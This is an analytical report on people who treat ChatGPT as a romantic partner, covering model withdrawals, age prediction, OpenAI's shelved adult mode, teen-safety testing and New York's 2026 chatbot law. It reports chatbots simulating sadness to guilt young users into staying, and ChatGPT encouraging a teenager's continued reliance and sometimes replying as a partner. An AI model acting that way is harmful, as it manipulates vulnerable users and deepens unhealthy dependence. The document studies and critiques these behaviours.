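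## ChatGPT's rerouted conversations, age prediction and postponed adult mode

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, whereas Character.AI set out to offer relationships with characters. Some users still came to treat ChatGPT as a partner, and several of OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026 affected them. The company withdrew a model that many of them loved, began routing users' emotional messages to other models, promised adults erotica that it has not delivered, and built a system to estimate which users are under 18.

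### How an assistant became a partner

Much of the evidence on people in love with ChatGPT comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. For their paper *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They used software to group the posts by subject, then had a language model code each one for details such as which chatbot the writer used and what need it met.

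OpenAI's products came up in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Users of those two apps have their own forums, so these figures are a poor measure of which chatbot is most popular for romance. But they show that many people had formed relationships with a product that wasn't marketed to them as a companion.

Most of those who explained how their relationship with a chatbot began said they had not been looking for one. Of all posts, 10.2% described an accidental start and 6.5% a deliberate one. The accidental relationships most often began while the person was using the chatbot for work or another practical task. One writer opened an account "to see what all the fuss was about", began saying please and thank you, and eventually gave the chatbot a name. Some members may have played down how much they wanted a companion, to avoid sounding lonely.

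Users shaped their companions by telling ChatGPT which replies sounded wrong, praising the ones they liked, and saving a description of the companion's style. But OpenAI controlled the model, and if it replaced the model, the companion could sound like someone else even with the same name and memories.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions, with GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people.

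The forum posts cover only the first withdrawal. About 252 of them (16.7%) were mainly about coping with updates and loss. By the paper's percentages, about 68 of these described a rupture or bereavement. One writer was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Another called the week without GPT-4o crushing and said the day it came back was one of the best of their life. For that person, restoring the model seems to have undone much of the harm.

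Because OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, getting a companion back cost money. One user had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for it.

These posts can't show how common such grief was. The researchers could download only top-ranked posts, and emotional posts are more likely to reach the top. The collection also ends in August 2025, just after the withdrawal, when feelings were probably at their strongest. A second language model that coded the same posts agreed only moderately with the first. There is little doubt that some users grieved, though, because De Freitas and colleagues found a similar reaction to GPT-5 on a different forum.

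### Messages answered by another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching models for some sensitive messages in ChatGPT. Software checked each message for signs of acute distress and for other sensitive or emotional content. If it found any, a version of GPT-5 wrote the reply, even if a subscriber had selected GPT-4o. The next message could go back to GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety instructions more consistently. ChatGPT would identify the model if asked.

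For someone writing about suicide, a more careful reply is probably worth some loss of warmth. But people also write emotionally to a partner when nothing is wrong or when they have had a bad day. A user who did so could get one reply that sounded unlike their companion before its usual manner returned. This resembles what Replika users experienced in 2023, when their companions' old manner came and went.

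It is unclear whether rerouting caused comparable distress. *My Boyfriend is AI* covers only posts from before rerouting began, and the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues tested companions that turned cold entirely rather than for single messages. It is also unclear how many people in crisis got better help because of rerouting.

### Losing a model and losing sexual content

Most of the forum users who lost GPT-4o missed its manner of speaking and their shared history with it more than sexual content. In the forum posts, 23.3% of writers were mainly seeking romantic companionship and 3.2% a sexual or intimate connection. About 23 of the posts on updates were about a change to ChatGPT's voice, which had upset people who felt that their companion no longer sounded like itself.

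One user wrote that even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, ChatGPT "pretty much won't go any further than a kiss". Another said their "AI husband" had rejected them for the first time in ten months of marriage, and blamed changes to GPT-4o. The cause could have been a stricter filter or a cooler tone, and the user had no way to tell which. Censorship came up in 8.1% of posts, though those complaints may not all have been about sex.

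One user instead complained that ChatGPT had started flirting and pushing towards sex, and suspected the company of manipulation. As on Replika, it mattered whether the user had asked for sexual content.

An adult mode would therefore not have satisfied everyone OpenAI had upset. Allowing erotica and keeping GPT-4o were separate decisions, so an adult mode could have launched without bringing back GPT-4o's personality.

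There is little evidence that these users left ChatGPT. About 44 of the 1,506 posts (2.9%) mentioned switching platforms, and the paper does not break these down by reason. One member thought they probably wouldn't move, because leaving would be hard, but considered it foolish not to have a "plan B". ChatGPT's total audience grew from 800 million weekly users in January 2026 to over 1 billion in September. That doesn't show that companion users stayed, because the total would have changed very little even if a million of them had left.

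### The adult mode that has not arrived

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The announcement surprised his staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. That month Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text at launch, but not erotic images, voice or video. These limits would have made adult mode narrower than Replika's old offering, which included selfies, but would have done little about dependence, since people become attached through conversation.

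In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but said the feature was still coming. By the end of the month, the Financial Times had reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI had confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

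These explanations are compatible, since a company that is cutting back can easily drop an unpopular feature. The Next Web called the plan "ultimately abandoned", but OpenAI's own explanation left the decision open. On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, a Brazilian newspaper column, reported that there was still no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotic requests remained in place. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

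### The argument for treating adults like adults

Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, reported that Altman presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults". In his announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful to many people without them. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films.

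The argument for allowing adults to use ChatGPT for erotica deserves to be taken seriously. Written erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and many people read it. A ban for everyone stops adults from getting a love story with a bedroom scene, and a filter strict enough to enforce it will also block some harmless affection. If OpenAI can tell adults from teenagers, it can apply stricter rules only to teenagers. Adults can also get erotica from less restrictive chatbots, such as xAI's Grok, so a refusal from ChatGPT may do little to protect them.

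The comparison with films works well for a single erotic story but is less convincing for a companion chatbot, which remembers its user and replies. OpenAI's council of outside advisers on wellbeing focused on companion use. When the company briefed them in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the adult mode, warning that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One adviser, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the advisers that it intended to go ahead.

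OpenAI employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the displacement of real relationships. The company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes that lacked consent or involved children. Confirming that every user was an adult would not solve that problem.

The advisers' warning about dependence was expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether adding erotica to ChatGPT would make attachment stronger or more harmful. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 9.5% of posts described emotional dependence or addiction, about three times the share in which sex was the main need. So people evidently become dependent even when sex isn't the main attraction, and banning erotica won't prevent that. Adding it could still make things worse for people already attached, so OpenAI's stated wish to study the question first was sensible.

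OpenAI also had a commercial motive to launch adult mode. According to The Decoder, Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. That motive does not make the argument about adult freedom wrong, but it is a reason to give weight to advisers who did not stand to gain from the launch.

OpenAI's age gate was not reliable enough to answer the advisers' objection about minors, and even a reliable one would not answer their objection about dependence among adults.

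### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics the user talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for under-18s, which include limits on sexual, romantic and violent role-play.

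The age estimate can change over time, so an adult who has had a romantic relationship with ChatGPT for months may suddenly get the teenage version. OpenAI then emails them an invitation to verify their age.

Users appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID, or both. It compares the ID photo with the selfie and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

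This is a fairly limited disclosure, but face scans are least useful for people close to 18, so a 19-year-old is probably more likely than a 50-year-old to need a document. Once a user passes the age check, OpenAI stops predicting their age, so adults avoid repeated checks, but the prediction system also won't catch a minor whom Persona has wrongly passed.

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. But according to its later help page, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them to the teenage version, while for others the option depends on the account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system classified some adults as teenagers during the rollout, and that they saw the check as an invasion of privacy.

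### What a 12% error would mean

The only public error rate is for the opposite mistake, classing minors as adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at times done this with about 12% of minors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the figure from that report, so it is not independent confirmation. The figure may well be out of date, because OpenAI has kept adjusting the system, but no newer one appears to be public.

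The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At the reported 12 per cent error rate, the system would mistake at most 12 million of them for adults. The real number could be much lower, because teenagers who give their true age go straight into the teenage version and the error rate may apply only to the rest. If, for illustration, half gave their true age, the system would miss 6 million. Some of those would never ask for erotica, and if the adult mode had required everyone to verify their age through Persona, a wrong prediction alone would not have let them in.

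OpenAI could lower the 12% by restricting accounts at a lower predicted probability that the user is under 18. The minors it misses now are those whose activity looks most like an adult's, perhaps because they use ChatGPT late at night or write about a job, so this change would probably restrict more adults too.

ChatGPT's size makes this expensive. With 1 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, there are nine adults for every minor. **In the table below, the 12% in the first row is the reported figure, and all the other error rates are invented.**

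| Cut-off | Minors missed, of 100 million | Adults restricted, of 900 million | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 million (12%) | 18 million (2%) | 17% |
| Lower | 8 million (8%) | 36 million (4%) | 28% |
| Lowest | 4 million (4%) | 81 million (9%) | 46% |

The first reduction catches 4 million more minors and restricts 18 million more adults, or 4.5 adults for each minor. The second catches another 4 million minors but restricts 45 million more adults, about 11 for each minor. Easy appeals would reduce the burden on adults willing to send a selfie.

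The best cut-off also depends on what the age gate restricts. A minor whom the system mistakes for an adult today still gets a version of ChatGPT that restricts erotica. If the same gate controlled access to an adult mode, that mistake could expose the minor to explicit chat, so OpenAI would have good reason to accept misclassifying more adults as minors. It could instead leave the general cut-off unchanged and ask for proof of age only from people who wanted erotica. Adults who declined would lose only that feature.

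### ChatGPT for Teens

While the adult mode stayed on hold, OpenAI added to its protections for minors. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that switches on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the system predicts that they are under 18. Much of it concerns homework, but the changes relevant to companionship limit how human ChatGPT may seem.

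OpenAI already blocked romantic and sexual role-play for minors. Its updated rules, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), add that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, said her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it". These rules address attachment more directly than a sexual content filter does.

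OpenAI also lets teenagers adjust how warm, friendly and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm voice can affect a teenager even if the model says it has no feelings.

Torney works for Common Sense Media, a US charity that campaigns on children's use of technology. The charity tested ChatGPT before and after the launch. For its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most came from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17.

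ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. That is a good result, but it can't be attributed to the new version. ChatGPT was less consistent when romance was only implied, and sometimes answered as a partner would.

ChatGPT's limits on friendliness changed very little. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch, and most of the answers were effectively the same. When a tester mentioned that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When told that a user might have a crush on it, ChatGPT declined the romance, said there was no need to be embarrassed, and offered to keep chatting as friends.

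Common Sense Media counts the reply about the crush as a failure because ChatGPT rarely suggested that users talk to an adult when the risk was their attachment to the chatbot itself. The reply's kindness has some merit, though, because people who imagine a companion becoming cold expect to mourn it, and a teenager who has just confessed a crush may be easily hurt. ChatGPT could have been just as kind while suggesting that the teenager talk to someone they trust.

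The charity rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, mainly because of how it handled crises rather than sexual content. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a referral to help. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its answers to these prompts before the launch and 23% after, but its recommendations to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. A missing hotline number could matter far more to a teenager who confides in ChatGPT about suicide than whether the chatbot claims to have personal preferences.

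The two rounds of tests took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. The charity also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the answers. But it published its methods and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing this.

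The testers also checked whether age prediction would catch a child using an adult's account. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. In some prompts, they stated outright that the user was 13. OpenAI's system never moved any account to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

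A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on an account's history, and a few test accounts can't provide an error rate to replace the 12%. Still, a user's statement that they are 13 ought to be among the easiest signals to act on. ChatGPT even gave the user's age as 13 in some replies, so a parent who saw them could easily have assumed that the protections were on.

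## New York's 2026 chatbot law and adults who do not prove their age

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York Senate bill S9051-B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot's operator may then offer a user in the state certain "unsafe AI companion features" only after using an acceptable method to establish that the user is an adult. These features include sexually explicit content, but many concern emotions, relationships and memory. OpenAI has a similar default for ChatGPT, applying its protections for under-18s when it is unsure of a user's age.

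The date could still change. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027 instead. It also mentions an approval memo, attached to the bill, that might alter the bill's terms.

### Which chatbots and features the law covers

The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This is much broader than New York's earlier companion law, which stays in force. The new law appears to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, which rules written only for dedicated companion apps leave out, but no court or regulator has confirmed that reading.

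The law exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for adult-entertainment businesses, points out that adult platforms get no general exemption (Silverstein (2026), in *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027*). An app that bans minors in its terms must still establish that its users are adults.

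The law lists twelve kinds of restricted feature. Several concern chatbots that present themselves as people. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, or deceive minors about being a machine. It also may not flatter users, bring up their emotions unprompted, or use personal or health information that they shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

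Other clauses cover sexually explicit content, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and promotion of suicide, self-harm or drug abuse. The attorney general can also add to the list, by regulation, other designs that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

A sexual content filter would therefore not be enough to comply. The law's definition of "sexually explicit conduct" comes from a federal statute about images, so it is unclear how explicit a written scene must be to count. A kiss almost certainly would not count, but a companion that kisses the user as her boyfriend is claiming a personal relationship, which a different clause restricts.

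### How an operator can establish that someone is an adult

The law relies partly on age-assurance rules that the attorney general wrote for the SAFE for Kids Act, a New York law on personalised social media feeds. Those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Until then, a simpler test in the chatbot law seems to apply. That test might last longer, because the clause can be read as keeping it in place until the attorney general also writes rules specifically for chatbots.

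Under the simpler test, an operator needs a reasonable method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. The operator can take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A face scan would qualify because it works without government ID, so operators don't have to offer an anonymous check.

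The SAFE rules are stricter. They allow face or voice estimates, inferences from account activity, and identity documents, but an accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. They also cap how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult, at 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. OpenAI's reported 12% error rate could pass or fail, depending on the ages of the minors mistaken for adults.

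Because the SAFE rules accept inference, an adult who refuses to show a document keeps every feature without doing anything if the operator's system infers from their account that they are an adult. The adults most at risk of losing features are those whom the system cannot confidently identify as adults and those who use apps with no such system.

The law counts someone as a "covered minor" only if the operator actually knows they are under 18, so an operator that honestly mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult appears to comply. An operator also complies if it wrongly restricts an adult, and the law gives that adult no right of appeal. The main legal risk is offering the features without an acceptable check, so a cautious company will restrict anyone it is unsure about.

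Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to repay money or destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Lawmakers did not specify whether a violation means one user, one conversation or one message. Even if each user counts as only one violation, a company with 1,000 unchecked users could face a penalty of up to $25 million. Bot Mutiny reports that the original bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the signed version does not provide for private lawsuits.

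### One adult who refuses an age check

This example is based on the law's text, and the person is invented. Ruth is 52, lives in Buffalo, and has had a romantic companion on a dedicated app for two years. The app cannot infer her age. In January it asks for a face scan or an ID, and she refuses both because the company also holds her intimate chats.

| What the companion did in December | Restricted feature | Ruth's position in January |
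|---|---|---|
| Called itself her boyfriend | Claiming a personal relationship | Lost |
| Told her it had missed her | Suggesting human emotions | Lost |
| Wrote explicit scenes with her | Sexually explicit conduct | Lost |
| Asked, unprompted, if she was still grieving for her brother | Unprompted emotional questions | Lost |
| Remembered her back operation | Using health information from an earlier session | Lost |
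| Told her which film it preferred | Personal opinions | Lost, even if she asks |
| Praised her poems | Flattery | Unclear |
| Wrote mild love stories about other people | None | Kept |
| Helped with recipes and work emails | None | Kept |

Ruth can still tell the chatbot that she is sad and get a kind answer, but it cannot answer as someone who loves her, and she may have to explain her brother's death again the next day. In theory, she loses more than Replika's users did in 2023, when they lost erotic role-play but their companions kept their names and memories.

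Unlike them, she can reverse the change by proving her age. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this option reduces the loss but does not remove it. How much it helps Ruth depends on what the operator does with her history. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. But the clause itself restricts using such information and does not mention storing it. An operator could therefore lock the chatbot's memories of Ruth and restore them later, though a cautious one might delete them.

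The law applies only while a user is physically in New York, so Ruth's companion could return to normal while she visits her sister in Ohio. An Ohio resident's companion could also be restricted during a visit to Buffalo.

### One operator's three choices

Suppose Ruth's app belongs to a small Texas company with no office in New York. The law still applies because the company has users in New York. The company can check ages, remove the features for everyone in the state, or stop serving New York.

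Age checks would let the company keep the product unchanged for adults who pass. The company does not have to check everyone who signs up. In comments on the SAFE rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center recommended turning restricted features off by default and checking only users who ask for them (EPIC (2025)). This would spare many users of a general assistant from a check, but most users of a romantic companion app would ask for the restricted features and so would still be checked.

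A company could avoid age checks altogether by removing the restricted features. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January, but the law requires this only of operators that offer a restricted feature. It is difficult, however, to make sure that a language model never flatters anyone or gives an opinion. A company might argue that an occasional slip does not count because the law targets "design features", but it would have no ruling to rely on.

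Leaving New York would be the simplest choice for a chatbot company but the worst for its existing users there, who would lose everything the chatbot offers, including recipes. The company would also need a reliable way to tell where users are.

The best choice depends heavily on the company's size. **All figures in this table are invented.** Each New York subscriber pays $120 a year. Age checks, testing and a restricted version cost $100,000 in the first year, and the company keeps 80% of its subscribers. If it removes the features instead, it spends $40,000 and keeps 30%.

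| Choice | Result with 5,000 subscribers | Result with 500 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Check ages | $380,000 | −$52,000 |
| Remove the features | $140,000 | −$22,000 |
| Leave New York | $0 | $0 |

With these numbers, checking ages makes more financial sense than leaving the state once the company has about 1,040 subscribers there. That threshold would be lower if the vendor charged only per check, or if other states adopted similar rules and the company could spread its fixed costs over more users. The company would have little time to prepare, because the law takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

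### How California and Italy treat the same adult

California's Senate Bill 243 would not interfere with Ruth's relationship. It imposes safety, disclosure and reporting duties on companies that offer companion chatbots to Californians, wherever the companies are based. Most of these duties began on 1 January 2026, and annual reports begin in July 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. As signed, the law gives minors extra protections when the operator knows that they are minors. These include reminders to take breaks and measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. Adults do not have to prove their age, but a teenager who lies about their age may not get the extra protections.

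California added a stricter law in September 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that companies will have to assess their chatbots' risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Auditors can judge a whole system, which may work better than deciding whether one compliment is flattery. But a company could pass an audit with a chatbot that still tells a lonely child it loves them, unless the auditor tests for that.

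In its orders against Replika, Italy's data protection authority also rejected an age check that relied on users' own statements, but it used privacy law and did not tell Replika how to talk to adults.

| | New York S9051-B | California SB 243 | Italy's Replika orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Features unsafe for minors | Safety, disclosure and reporting | Unlawful use of personal data |
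| Age check | Needed to offer restricted features | Not needed for adult features | Needed to register |
| Effect on an adult who refuses | Loses restricted features | None | May be unable to use the app |

Italy's initial order was harsher on adults than New York's law will be, because it closed Replika to everyone in the country.

### Protecting minors from manipulation

Supporters of New York's law are right that sexual content is only part of the danger. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the sponsor's memo as citing chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. The law's clauses on emotions and relationships directly address this behavior, which a sexual content filter would miss.

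The law could affect many teenagers. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). The survey did not measure harm, and nobody has yet tested whether New York's restrictions would reduce dependence.

The memory clause could make some teenagers less safe. A 15-year-old might mention self-harm on Monday and write on Tuesday that they have given away their favourite things. Tuesday's message is much more worrying in light of Monday's, but the clause bars the chatbot from using what it learned the day before, with no exception for emergencies. This could matter often, as 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 in a RAND study cited by Yanes had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.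 A narrow exception for safety would fix the problem without letting the chatbot use what teenagers confided earlier to seem closer to them.

Business groups object that the law also covers harmless products. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a lobbying memo on an earlier draft, argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. This is an overstatement, since minors can still use a chatbot without the restricted features. But the memo's objection about homework tools is partly justified, because a chatbot that calls itself "your tutor" may be claiming a professional relationship or an authority role, and an open-ended tutor would not qualify for the exemption.

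The wording on flattery is also broader than it needs to be. Popular AI notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. Lawmakers dropped that limit, so even "That's a smart question" might count. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general could settle much of this in regulations. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) states that the bill was written in partnership with the attorney general's office, so the office should know what the wording was meant to cover.

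### Privacy and adults' speech

Ruth's reason for refusing is reasonable. The law partly addresses her concern by requiring operators to delete age-check information immediately and use it only to check age. This may be stricter than current practice. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, deletes images within seven days, and a regulator might not consider that immediate.

Deletion rules still require users to trust the company, so a check that never gives the operator the information would be better. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2025) recommended that the SAFE rules require zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are over an age threshold without revealing who they are. If Ruth's app offered one, her main objection would largely disappear, but under the chatbot law's test the app can offer a face scan instead.

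The law is also open to a free speech objection, since adults must identify themselves or submit to an assessment before they can have certain lawful conversations. In the closest precedent, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. The majority held that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental.

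That reasoning supports New York's restriction on explicit content, at least where the content is as graphic as pornography. It gives much less support to restrictions on opinions, compliments and declarations of friendship, which states cannot normally keep from children as obscene. To defend those restrictions, New York would probably have to argue that it is regulating a manipulative product design. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that they were.

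Lawmakers included a provision under which the rest of the law could survive if a court struck down one clause. Ruth might then get back her companion's opinions but not the explicit scenes. As of 30 October, Bot Mutiny had found no enforcement action, regulation or court decision under the law. States can also sue without a chatbot law. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

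### Small operators and apps that ignore the law

OpenAI can afford annual certification more easily than a company with 500 subscribers in New York can. Exempting small operators would solve that problem, but it would leave minors unprotected on many companion apps, and small firms may have fewer safety staff. A certified age check that many apps could share would be a better remedy, particularly if the vendor charged only per user checked.

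The law could also push adults like Ruth towards apps that don't comply with it. The attorney general can sue companies outside New York, but collecting a penalty from an anonymous operator abroad is much harder. Such an app doesn't check ages, but it may have weaker privacy and no protection against unwanted advances, so a user who leaves over privacy could end up worse off.

People with the equipment and skill have a lawful alternative, which is to run a model privately on their own computer. Popular AI points out that the law does not expressly ban this, although someone who offers a self-hosted companion to the public may count as an operator. Ruth could have a companion that no company can see or alter, but she would have to set it up herself and would have no company to turn to if it behaved badly.

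The risk that adults will move to apps that ignore the law is a good reason to make the age check as private as possible, because adults who accept the check have one less reason to leave. It is a weaker argument against having any check, because although some minors will also find those apps, others will stay on the apps they already use, where the restrictions could still protect them.

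## Moving a companion to a less restricted app

People who leave an app over its filter or age check often try to port their companion, which means recreating it on another service from saved chats, memories and instructions. If porting works, a company that restricts a companion may lose the customer without ending the customer's relationship with the companion. But many of the best-documented moves followed a shutdown or a change of model, and the destination apps have restrictions too.

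### What users copy and what they leave behind

Users can copy a companion's character description and memories to a new app, but the new app usually has to use a different language model because the original stays on the first company's computers.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed people who had moved companions from ChatGPT to another service. These users generally copied their memory logs and custom instructions (standing directions for how the chatbot should behave) into the new service. Some had kept detailed records of the relationship in Google Docs or a note-taking app, often with the chatbot's help. They regularly had to trim these files because the chatbot could remember only a limited amount.

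Suppose a user has a million words of chats and the new app accepts 2,000 words of background (both figures are invented). The user must then condense the chats to 0.2% of their length. Some apps can search a longer archive for relevant passages, but the model still uses only the passages the search finds.

The new companion would sound different even with a perfect record of the old one. A language model writes a reply by predicting likely text, and models with different training make different predictions from the same description. Two models instructed to have a dry sense of humour will make different jokes. They will also refuse different requests, so a move can restore sexual content that the old app blocked or remove content that it allowed.

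Users' descriptions fit this. One interviewee said that her companion on Grok, xAI's chatbot, "still says all the same things" as on ChatGPT but was "maybe a little less poetic". A man who moved his companion to Google's Gemini accepted that it would be "a little bit different".

Moving a companion to another app preserves its memories fairly well but its personality less reliably. This is a drawback because Strohminger and Nichols found that personality matters more than memory to whether someone seems the same person. Some users still recognised their companions, perhaps because a detailed description and a shared history were enough for them, or because they badly wanted the move to succeed.

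### Moves from ChatGPT to other assistants

Between October and December 2025, Lee and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, interviewed 13 people, and surveyed members of several AI companion communities. The survey drew 502 responses, but most were spam or of poor quality, and they kept 43.

At least six of the 13 interviewees had moved a companion from ChatGPT. Two chose Grok, and the others chose Claude, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat or a model on their own computer. They moved because of new guardrails and model updates, including the replacement of GPT-4o, and because they believed OpenAI was inconsiderate towards people with companions. Interviewees liked that Grok had fewer guardrails, though its "frat-boy" manner put some of them off.

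People are unlikely to have moved to Claude for sexual freedom, because Anthropic's training discourages romantic and sexual role-play. Interviewees described Claude as nice and understanding. Some people who leave an app after a restriction evidently want a familiar tone or a company they trust more, and will accept a service that is just as strict about sex.

The paper lists ChatGPT among the platforms used by all six interviewees, so some of them may have kept a companion there too. Their accounts are good evidence that users move companions to other apps, but weaker evidence that they leave ChatGPT.

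Forum users regularly discussed moving their companions. The researchers' software sorted about 2,000 threads into topics, placing 156 under experiences of different models and moving between platforms, and another 25 under local models, migration and backups. Together these are about 9% of the threads, though a thread may include several people who moved or none. In the survey, most respondents preferred to stay on one platform and were more willing to switch models within it. They disagreed sharply about whether they could take their companion to any platform they liked.

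Lee and colleagues conclude that guardrails and updates rarely ended relationships, and they question whether restricting access to companionship is the best way to protect people. The first claim is weaker than it looks because they recruited mainly through active companion communities. They accepted people whose relationships had ended, but someone who met a refusal and went back to using ChatGPT for work had little reason to be in those communities. The study shows that committed users go to great lengths to keep a companion, but it can't show how many less committed users were put off by a guardrail.

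### Users who separate the companion from the app

Moving a companion to another app makes sense only to someone who believes that the companion can exist apart from the service that runs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that many users believe this. The researchers used a language model to flag which of 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums might concern the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. They then read about 800 posts, over six rounds, until new ones added nothing to their categories.

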